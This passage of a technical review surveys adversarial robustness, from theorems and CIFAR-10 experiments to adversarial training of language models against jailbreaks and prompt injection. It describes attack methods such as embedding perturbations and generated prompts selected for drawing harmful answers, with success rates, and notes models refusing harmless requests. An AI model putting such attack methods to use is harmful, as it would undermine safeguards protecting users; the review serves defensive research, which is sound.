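The square root comes from a trade-off in margin width. Take the best linear classifier and multiply its weights by about 1/γ, so that correctly classified inputs further than γ from the attack's reach have almost no loss. Inputs closer than that make up a share of order γ. The inputs the classifier gets wrong make up a share OPT, and a convex loss keeps growing on the wrong side of the boundary, so each of them can cost about 1/γ. The total is of order

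OPT/γ + γ

which is smallest at γ = √OPT. With OPT = 1%, that means γ = 0.1 and a total of 0.2.

The term γ vanishes if no inputs lie near the boundary. Suppose every input, including the mislabelled ones, is at least 0.2 from the best boundary and the attack can move inputs by 0.1. The learner can then set γ = 0.1, and the convex loss reaches a robust error of order 10 × OPT. So the convex loss is also within a constant factor of the best when a clear gap separates the classes.

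The sigmoidal loss limits how much each noisy example can add to the total loss, but it isn't convex, so gradient descent might get stuck. Zou and colleagues show that its steps still bring the weight vector close to the direction of the best one. Their proof requires data with the same variance in every direction and enough inputs near the origin. The best robust classifier's error on unaltered inputs must also be at most on the order of the attack radius, r.

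For Euclidean attacks, the number of examples in this theorem is of order d/(δ²r⁴). With d = 100, r = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, that is 100 million, ignoring constants. The theorem for convex losses has no explicit power of d for these attacks, but it assumes inputs of length at most 1. Zou and colleagues apply it to the standard Gaussian, whose inputs have length about √d, so a dependence on d should reappear once the inputs are rescaled.

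For ℓ∞ attacks, the bounds also depend on the dimension d. The bound for convex losses becomes d^(1/4)·√OPT + √d·OPT, while the sigmoidal one is at worst d^(1/4)·OPT. For d = 3,072, as in CIFAR-10, and OPT = 1%, the convex bound is 1.3 and therefore useless, whereas the sigmoidal bound is about 0.07. But the sigmoidal result only covers attacks up to a size of order d^(−3/4), which is about 0.002 here.

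Both results are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the convex loss does worse. Neither shows that training reaches OPT, partly for computational reasons. Zou and colleagues cite a result that, without assumptions about the data, no efficient algorithm can get within a constant factor of the best linear classifier's error, even without an adversary.

### Does any theorem cover realistic training?

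None of the theorems discussed so far shows that training a deep network with an ordinary PGD attack on a finite sample leads to low robust error. The organising inequality applies to that case, but it doesn't show that training makes its terms small. The theorems that do follow the training process each simplify something:

| Result | Attack used in training | Model | Quantity it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
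| Gao and colleagues | any | very wide networks | the attack's loss on the training set |
| Mianjy and Arora | PGD with a modified loss | two layers, linearly separable data | error on new data, except under attacks that only just succeed |
| Zou and colleagues | exact | linear classifiers | robust error on new data |
| Li and Telgarsky | exact | one hidden layer, weights near their starting values | robust risk on new data |
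| Sinha and colleagues | gradient ascent with a distance penalty | deep networks with smooth activations | average loss on new data after a small shift |

Sinha and colleagues come closest, because their attack is practical and their certificate covers deep networks and finite samples. But they prove only that gradient descent reaches a point where the gradient is small, and the loss there could still be high. A high loss would show up in the certificate, but the certificate's sampling term is too large to give a useful bound for a big network.

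More recent work has strengthened individual parts of the analysis. The 2026 bound by Xiao and colleagues covers the exact worst-case loss of deep networks on a finite sample, but not whether training makes that loss small. Tian and Mao's 2025 stability bound concerns only the generalisation gap, which can be small even when the robust error is high.

Li and Telgarsky left open whether training with a weaker attack such as PGD can guarantee robustness against the best possible attack. They suspect that this guarantee may be too strong to expect and suggest a guarantee against PGD itself as a more modest goal.

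## What do experiments on image classifiers show about the two errors?

For networks trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, most of the robust error on test images is sampling error. These networks can correctly classify almost every attacked training image but still misclassify about half of the attacked test images, and adding generated images to the training set closes much of that gap. It is less clear how much imperfect training attacks contribute, because the largest experiments did not vary the training attack.

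### Four gaps for one network

Xiao and colleagues compared their 2026 complexity bound with measurements on 88 VGG networks, a family of convolutional image classifiers. They trained the networks on 10,000 to 50,000 images from CIFAR-10 or from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Some networks received ordinary training, and others trained against 20-step PGD with ε = 8/255. The test attack was PGD with 40 steps. VGG-19, the deepest of the networks, had these error rates on CIFAR-10:

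| Training | Error | Training images | Test images | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ordinary | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 |
| Ordinary | robust | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Adversarial | ordinary | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 |
| Adversarial | robust | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 |

The zero in the second row can't be used to judge how well the ordinary network generalises. The network misclassifies every attacked training image, and its test error can't exceed 100%, so its robust gap can't be positive.

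Xiao and colleagues explain the other three gaps with the two factors in their bound. The ordinary gap rises from 10.45 to 26.34 points when only the network changes, which they attribute to larger weight norms relative to the margins. For the adversarially trained network, the gap rises from 26.34 to 58.90 points when only the task changes, which they attribute to the factor that doesn't depend on the training algorithm.

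The second increase is much larger than the roughly 6% that an attack of this size adds to the matching bound from 2024. Part of the increase may come from the margins. Xiao and colleagues measure this network's margins on attacked images, but the ordinary gap depends on the margins of unaltered images, which are larger.

### Do large weights cause the gap?

Adversarial training consistently gave a larger product of weight norms than ordinary training of the same architecture. This correlation fits the bound, but it does not hold across architectures. The product is at least a thousand times larger for VGG-19 than for VGG-11, yet their gaps cover a similar range. Xiao and colleagues note that larger networks naturally have larger norms, so they compare the two kinds of training only within an architecture.

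Weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step, provides more direct evidence. Adding it to adversarial training reduced both the norms and the robust gap of VGG-16 and VGG-19. However, weight decay also makes the training images harder to fit, and the gap can shrink just because training error rises. For VGG-16, the gap was smallest at weight decays between 0.003 and 0.007, but Xiao and colleagues used 0.0005 in their main experiments because it gave the best robust accuracy. At 0.009, the network was wrong on 90% of both training and test images, no better than guessing among ten classes, so its gap was zero.

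Xiao and colleagues suspect that networks with small weights can't fit attacked training images, which would force the weights to grow during adversarial training. Large weights would then be partly a result of how hard the images are to fit. They haven't tested this on a large scale. Xu and Zhang cite a 2023 study by Kim and colleagues as evidence that no single measure reliably indicates how well robustness will generalise.

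### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and followed the robust error throughout training. Shortly after the first cut in the step size, at epoch 100, robust error on test images fell to 43.2%. It then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust error on training images kept falling. The same pattern appeared on every dataset they tried:

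| Dataset | ε | Lowest robust test error | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

In robust overfitting, error under the same kind of attack falls on training images but rises on test images, so the sampling error must be growing. This distinguishes robust overfitting from catastrophic overfitting.

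Since test error rises after the step size is cut, Rice and colleagues also tried reducing it more gradually. This made the test error curve smoother but didn't prevent robust overfitting, and the lowest error was always higher than with sudden cuts.

Early stopping keeps the weights from the best epoch instead of the last. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached a robust error of 42.3%, compared with the 43.4% reported for TRADES with the same architecture and test attack. The TRADES result also depended on early stopping. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES training to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. They conclude that early stopping could match the gains of nearly all recent improvements to adversarial training.

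Choosing the best epoch by its error on test images makes a result look better than it is. Rice and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on a smaller network and held out 1,000 training images to choose the epoch. Robust test error was 46.9%, almost the same as the 46.7% they got when they chose the epoch on the test set.

No other remedy used alone did as well as early stopping. On the same smaller network, penalising the weights left robust error at 53% or more at the end of training. Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, gave 48.8%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images, gave 49.1%. Wider networks had lower robust error, but the gap between the best and final epochs remained at every width. Only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. Adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier lowered robust error to 40.2% at the best epoch.

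*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) later showed that data augmentation, which alters the training images, can help if the final network uses an average of the weights from many training steps. The paper attributes the earlier failures to using augmentation without this averaging.

### From 50,000 images to 50 million

A fivefold increase in data can raise ordinary accuracy much more than robust accuracy. When Xiao and colleagues increased the CIFAR-100 training set from 10,000 to 50,000 images, VGG-16's accuracy after ordinary training rose from 26% to 63%, while its robust accuracy after adversarial training rose only from 12% to 19%. For CIFAR-10, researchers have built much larger training sets by adding images from other collections, as Carmon and colleagues did, or by generating new ones.

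In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) started from a network with a robust accuracy of 57.14% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Additional real images had raised this to 65.87%. They instead trained a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise, on the original 50,000 images and added its output to the training set. Robust accuracy reached 66.10%, so generated images could replace the additional real ones.

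Even very poor generated images can improve robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixel values of each class and drew a million blurry images from these distributions. Adding them raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points when original images made up 80% of each training batch. Robust accuracy fell when less than half the batch was original.

Everything the generator has learned comes from the original 50,000 images, so its output doesn't add new independent examples of the true distribution. The n in the bounds doesn't grow to the number of generated images. With enough generated images, the classifier approaches the lowest robust risk on the generator's distribution, and the remaining error comes from the difference between that distribution and the true one. The generator helps if its assumptions about images are good enough to make this error smaller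 than the original sampling error.

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) tested how much image quality matters by varying the number of steps the diffusion model took. The measure of quality was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated and real images using the features of another network and is lower when they are more alike. With a million generated images, robust accuracy rose from 57.8% at an FID of 35.5 to 63.4% at an FID of 1.8.

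They also varied the number of generated images while keeping the network, the training time and the training attack the same. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, and under 40-step PGD:

| Generated images | Best epoch, AutoAttack | Last epoch, AutoAttack | Last epoch, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 54.37% | 45.29% | 46.47% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% | 54.95% |
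| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% | 63.69% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% | 64.88% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% | 65.23% |

Without generated images, robust overfitting lowers robust test accuracy by 9 points, and robust accuracy at the end of training is nearly 60 points higher on training images than on test images. With 500,000 generated images, robust overfitting disappears. As the number of generated images grows, robust accuracy falls on the training images and rises on the test images, consistent with the organising inequality.

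Increasing the number of generated images from 500,000 to 50 million adds less than 2 points of robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity, but the fixed training time also matters. Each run uses about 14 million generated images, counting repeats, so it can't use all of a set of 50 million. With 20 million images, training the same network six times as long raised robust accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3%. A larger network with 50 million images reached 70.69%.

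### Scaling laws for robustness

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted a formula to the effects of data and network size. For a network with N parameters trained on D generated images, they model the test loss as

A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where A, B, E, α and β are fitted numbers, and B and E also depend on the quality of the images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E is the loss that remains with unlimited amounts of both. The loss is the TRADES objective, which mixes ordinary and adversarial performance.

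They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million images, with seven levels of image quality. The fitted formula accurately predicted the loss on two sets of generated images left out of the fit. With good images, it's best to increase the network and the data at about the same rate as computing power grows, so a hundred times the computation calls for roughly ten times as much of each. With the worst images, the same increase in computation is better spent on a network about 29 times larger and only 3.5 times as much data.

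The formula suggested that the 70.69% network was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third as large on more data and reached 71.59%. With more computation and 300 million distinct generated images, they reached 73.71%.

Their extrapolation levels off at about 90% even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, up to a billion times as many as their best network used. The exact ceiling is uncertain because it lies far beyond the measurements, but the slow improvement is already visible in the data.

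RobustBench, a public leaderboard for these defences, still ranked the 73.71% network first on CIFAR-10 in April 2026. Other recent work uses diffusion models for more than generating images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains the classifier to match a diffusion model's internal representations and reports consistent gains across settings and datasets.

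### Images that no longer fit their labels

Part of the remaining error may come from attacks that change what an image shows, so that its original label is no longer correct. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on the 2,629 test images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. Three members of the research team classified about 64% of the altered images correctly on average, 25 percentage points below their accuracy on the unaltered versions.

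If people classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling in the scaling law. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered images invalid because they showed no clear object or looked like a different class. Excluding these images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The agreement between 90.46% and the fitted ceiling is suggestive, but it depends on responses from three people who knew the purpose of the study. The attack also targeted the network, not them, so 90.46% doesn't measure human robustness. The experiment does show that some of the robust error at ε = 8/255 comes from the choice of perturbation set, and neither more data nor a better attack would remove that part.

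### The inner gap in the test results

The attacks used in testing also miss some of the network's mistakes, so measured robust accuracy can only overstate the true figure. These misses affect only the reported number, whereas the inner gap during training affects what the network learns.

Small changes in an attack can matter when methods differ by only about a point. Rice and colleagues' version of PGD was slightly more effective than the one used to evaluate TRADES. It raised the robust error of their early-stopped network from 42.3% to 43.2%, close to the 43.4% originally reported for TRADES. The TRADES network's error under the stronger attack was 45.0%, so the early-stopped network still had the lower error.

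AutoAttack became the standard because it reduces this problem. It runs four different attacks, including modified versions of PGD, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. In a large-scale study, it gave lower robust accuracies than the original publications reported for almost every defence tested.

AutoAttack can also miss mistakes. MeanSparse, which removes small variations in a trained network's internal features, appeared to raise the leading CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced this to 73.10%, below the original network's accuracy. According to RobustBench, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 similarly appeared to rise from 42.67% to 44.78%, but was only 42.25% under an adapted attack.

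These weaknesses are far too small to explain the large gaps between training and test accuracy, unless even the strongest attacks miss many mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on the amount of data, more data raised robust accuracy by 19 points but did little to make PGD a more accurate test. PGD overstated last-epoch robust accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points relative to AutoAttack at every data size.

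A measured robust generalisation gap can also be too large or too small. The true gap equals the measured gap plus the share of test images on which the attack missed a mistake, minus the share of training images on which it missed one. VGG-19's measured gap of 58.90 points would therefore be too large if 40-step PGD missed mistakes on a larger share of training images than test images. This is plausible because the network trained against PGD on the training images, but the experiment doesn't measure it.

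### Experiments that would separate the two errors

To separate the effects of data and attack quality, researchers would need to train networks on every combination of several amounts of data and several attack strengths, then test them all with the same strong attack. None of the experiments above does this. Xiao and colleagues varied the number of images but always trained with 20-step PGD. Wang and colleagues varied the number and quality of generated images, and Bartoldson and colleagues also varied the size of the network, but both groups kept the training attack fixed.

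Schmidt and colleagues trained models with different combinations of subset size and perturbation size. The perturbation size determines which inputs the attack may use, but not how well it searches among them. The comparisons of PGD step sizes and stopping rules in the section on imperfect attacks varied the search but kept the amount of data fixed.

The fixed attack also limits what we can learn from the scaling law. Bartoldson and colleagues trained every network with 10-step PGD, so E includes any error that this attack would leave even with unlimited data and parameters, as well as the error from invalid images. A stronger training attack might lower E by exposing mistakes that PGD misses. Its examples might also be harder to fit, in which case networks would need more parameters and more data to benefit from it.

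## Does the same account hold for language models?

The same account holds only partly for language models. They show both errors, since they fail on kinds of prompts missing from the training data and on perturbations that the training attack didn't find. But the guarantees for classifiers don't apply to them, because the usual training loss bounds neither the worst-case loss over texts nor the chance of a harmful answer.

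### What changes when the input is text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Developers use adversarial training mainly to make the model refuse harmful requests even when an attacker rewords or extends them. Unlike an altered image, which should keep its label, an altered prompt doesn't have to keep its meaning, because the attack succeeds whenever the model produces harmful content.

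For language models, the perturbation set is finite but enormous. An attacker who may add 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁹⁰ options. The sampling bound for finite perturbation sets grows only with the logarithm of this number, but searching the set is hard because tokens can't be changed in small gradient steps. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that an earlier method that searched over text needed 2,570 passes through the model for each adversarial example.

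Their own method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), perturbs the embeddings instead. It lets each token's embedding move by up to ε and searches with ten signed gradient steps, much like PGD. This takes 20 passes per example, and by their count the whole training run needs 299 times less computation. Each training example consists of a harmful request x, a harmful answer and a refusal. The attack looks for the perturbation δ that makes the harmful answer most likely, and training then lowers

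log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ)

A model could achieve this by refusing everything, so CAT also trains on ordinary conversations.

For image classifiers, the loss at an attack's output can't exceed the worst-case loss. For language models, the loss at perturbed embeddings can exceed the worst loss over texts, because most points near a token's embedding don't correspond to any token. It can also be lower, because replacing a token with an unrelated one usually moves the embedding far outside the permitted ball. Xhonneux and colleagues set the ball's radius ε to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding's length, while two perpendicular embeddings of equal length are 141% of that length apart.

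The loss also misses some mistakes. When it is low, the model is unlikely to give the stored harmful answer but may still give a different one. So the first step of the organising inequality, that robust error is at most the robust risk, fails.

### Does training on embeddings protect against text?

The same account holds for language models in experiments, within limits. Xhonneux and colleagues trained five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters using an embedding attack, and robustness to text attacks improved considerably on average. One of the models, Gemma, became no more robust when they fine-tuned it in the same way without the attack. A single attack step worked about as well as ten but was slightly worse for usefulness.

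They also report a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under a text attack, and conclude that embedding attacks can be a reliable proxy. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that this correlation was computed from only four data points, all from versions of Gemma.

The training prompts caused a different failure. Most of them were blunt commands, and the models learned to react to that style, so they refused harmless requests phrased as blunt commands and answered harmful requests phrased in another style. A larger embedding perturbation would not necessarily fix this, because the prompts missing from the training set are constructed entirely differently.

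### Treating the two errors separately

Hu and colleagues attribute such failures to poor coverage of the true distribution, which they call data approximation error, rather than to optimisation error from an imperfect search. They suggest that coverage is poor because natural language is varied and because robust learning can require large samples, citing Schmidt and colleagues for the second point.

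Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates more training prompts with a diffusion language model. Most language models predict a response from a prompt, but a diffusion model learns the two jointly and can also produce prompts that fit a given response. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that drew the most harmful answers from the model they wanted to protect. They then ran CAT on these 1,600 prompts.

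They tested Llama3-8B on 100 harmful requests from a different collection, using five attacks. One of the five used diffusion-generated prompts. The table shows the share of requests on which each attack succeeded:

| Training | Best of the other four attacks | Generated prompts | Any of the five | Compliance on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| CAT | 13% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
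| Latent adversarial training | 15% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| Circuit breakers | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67% |
| MixAT | 4% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| Generated prompts, no embedding attack | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| DAT | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's hidden layers, circuit breakers redirect its internal representations of harmful content, and MixAT combines embedding attacks with text attacks. XSTest measures whether a model still answers harmless requests that sound harmful. The training data for circuit breakers included XSTest, which probably inflates their score on it.

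Addressing either error alone left the model open to attack on 88% of requests, and addressing both reduced this to 36%. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, was open to attack on 93% of requests with CAT and 18% with DAT. The comparison separates the two errors better than the image experiments do, because it changes the data and the training attack independently.

However, DAT's advantage over CAT depends on one test, which uses the same kind of generated prompts as DAT's training. Without that test, the other four attacks together break between 13% and 17% of requests after CAT and between 8% and 18% after DAT. The lower bound is the success rate of the best attack, and the upper bound is the sum of all four rates. The two methods may therefore be equally robust to these four attacks. The generated prompts do expose a real weakness, since they also transfer to other models much better than the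 other attacks tested for transfer.

The quality of the generated prompts mattered more than their number. Raising the number per behaviour from 1 to 16 lowered the success rate of the generated-prompt attack from 54% to 22%. When Hu and colleagues kept the 16 least effective prompts instead of the 16 most effective, the attack succeeded 61% of the time, more often than with a single effective prompt.

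### What the theorem covers

Hu and colleagues justify the generated prompts with a bound. Let R be the robust risk when prompts come from the true distribution of prompts that go with harmful responses, and let R_gen be the robust risk when the generator supplies the prompts. The bound uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of prompts. Let v (they write it as ε) be an upper limit on this distance, averaged over harmful responses. If the loss always lies between −M and M, then

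|R − R_gen| ≤ 2Mv

The proof is short. For a given response, turning one distribution into the other means moving a share of the probability equal to their distance. Moving a prompt's worth of probability changes the loss by at most 2M, so the average changes by at most 2M times the distance. Averaging over responses gives the result. With M = 1 and v = 0.05, the two risks differ by at most 0.1. (The main text defines R over all responses, but the proof needs the restriction to harmful ones.)

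Measuring v for text is hard because the true probabilities are unknown and long prompts almost never repeat in a sample. The value of v could also be large even for a good generator. If 30% of real prompts are in languages that the generator never uses, v is at least 0.3, and the bound allows a difference of 0.6M.

Filtering causes a larger problem because it means DAT doesn't train on the generator's distribution. Keeping the top 1.6% of prompts moves the distribution about 0.984 from the original. Even if the generator matched real prompts perfectly, the filtered prompts would be almost as far from them as possible, and the bound would be nearly 2M, a limit that holds for any two distributions. Yet filtering made the model more robust, probably because choosing the most harmful prompts is itself a search for high losses, so part of the gain comes from a stronger attack rather than better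 coverage.

The theorem also leaves out the error from using a finite sample. Hu and colleagues cite the improvement from 1 to 16 prompts as evidence for the theorem, but generating more prompts doesn't change v. The theorem averages over all harmful responses, while training uses responses for only 100 behaviours, so even a perfect prompt generator wouldn't close that gap. The generator does add outside knowledge because it was trained on other text, unlike the image generators trained only on CIFAR-10 images.

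Training also doesn't enforce the assumption that the loss is bounded. Clipping the loss would guarantee a bound, but Hu and colleagues removed the thresholds that kept CAT's loss from going too far, because removing them improved robustness.

The most serious mismatch concerns the perturbation set. Hu and colleagues set its radius to 10⁷, so only the number of attack steps, 20 for Llama and 40 for Qwen, limits the perturbation. Within that radius, an adversary could replace the embeddings of one prompt with those of any other prompt of the same length. The true worst-case loss would then be the same for both, and the choice of training prompts would hardly matter. It matters in practice because the attack stops early and stays near its starting point. Under the formal definition, almost all of the remaining error is therefore optimisation error, and better prompts help because the short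 search starts from better points.

### A theory based on in-context learning

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) ask why perturbing embeddings should protect against changes to the input. They study in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contains N pairs of an input xᵢ and an output yᵢ = w·xᵢ, where the hidden weights w differ from prompt to prompt. The model must predict the output for a new input.

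The model is a single attention layer without the usual nonlinearity, preceded by a matrix that turns inputs into embeddings. During training, the adversary can shift the embedding of every example by up to ε. In the test, it instead shifts the last m inputs by up to ρ each. The singular values σᵢ of the embedding matrix measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. The robust risk, here a squared error, is at most of order

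(1 + mρ²/N²) · Σᵢσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

where σ_min is the smallest singular value. If all the singular values equal s, setting ε = s halves the first part of the bound compared with ε = 0, and setting ε = 2s divides it by 17. Fu and Wang conclude that this clearly explains why continuous adversarial training works.

The bound also falls as the model becomes useless. In one dimension, with inputs of variance 1 and many examples, the trained model predicts the right answer multiplied by s²/(s² + ε²). At ε = s it predicts half the right answer, and at ε = 3s a tenth. As ε grows further, the prediction approaches 0 for every prompt, so attacks have less effect. The constant in the bound allows for the resulting error, so the bound keeps falling.

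We can't use the theory to determine which of the two errors dominates, because it removes both. Training averages over all possible tasks, so there is no sampling error. The theory also replaces the attack with a formula for an upper bound on the worst-case loss, as in certified training, so there is no error from an attack failing to find the worst case.

Fu and Wang propose penalising differences between the singular values of a language model's embedding matrix. Their results on six models were mixed. For Llama-2-7B, all six attacks succeeded less often than after CAT, and usefulness fell by less than 2 points. For Vicuna-7B, usefulness rose from 37% to 65% on a comparison with a reference model, but every attack succeeded more often. They also weighted the adversarial loss at 0.1, compared with 0.5 for CAT, so the penalty may not have caused these differences. Changing the penalty's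 strength had no consistent effect in the two models on which they tried this.

### Training on short attacks

An earlier analysis of the same kind asks how long the training attacks need to be. In the model that Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, study, the adversary adds m_train perturbed examples to the prompt in training and m_test in the test. For inputs with d coordinates, the robust risk is at most of order

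d + d²/N + N² · m_test² / m_train⁴

The last term depends on the ratio √m_test / m_train, so an attack four times as long requires training attacks only twice as long. But the bound never proves that the model is useful, because before simplification it is always at least four times the error of a model that outputs 0 for every input.

Fu and colleagues tested the idea on five language models. They trained the models against attacks that added 5 to 50 tokens of text, then tested them against attacks that added 5 to 120. Training with 20 added tokens lowered the attacks' success by at least 30% in every setting and took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training with 50.

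When the test used the same attack as training, the attack's success correlated with √m_test / m_train at more than 0.7 in every model. This supports the general pattern but not the square root in particular, since success would probably correlate with any ratio that rises with the test length and falls with the training length. With other attacks, the correlation was often weak, and for Llama-3-8B it lay between −0.12 and 0.26. In some of these cases, training had already reduced the attack's success to almost zero, leaving little variation to correlate.

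Training on longer attacks also didn't help against an attack that rewrites the whole request. On Vicuna-7B, that attack's success rate fell from 84% to 42% after training on 20-token attacks, but only to 55% after training on 50-token attacks.

### Which error matters more?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the variety of the training data matters more than its amount, but it doesn't show that data error generally outweighs attack error. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), training on 25% to 50% of the attack prompts usually worked about as well as training on all of them. But those prompts came from the same attacks, so a smaller sample could still cover the same kinds of failure. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) varied how it sampled harmful responses for safety training, and attributes the gain from a more diverse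 sample to covering more distinct failures.

Some defences need little variety in their training data. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a model that combine information from different tokens. It rejected 96.4% of attacks after training on plain harmful requests alone, and 96.6% after training on those requests and two families of attack prompts. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a defence must train on every kind of attack, although what the training changes in the model may matter as much as the data.

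The choice of inner surrogate can also matter. *SecPO* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model is asked to process. In six tests of training with embedding attacks, injections succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of texts. The perturbed embeddings weakened the defence, so the 2024 finding that embedding training protects against text attacks doesn't hold for every task.

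A stronger attack can also improve coverage, which makes the two errors hard to separate. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) trains a model on simulated versions of the internal activity that attacks produce. Without an adversarial search, the simulations covered little of the activity seen in real attacks, and robustness levelled off early. With the search, both rose quickly. Hu and colleagues' filtering may work similarly, by using the model's own failures to decide which prompts enter the training set.
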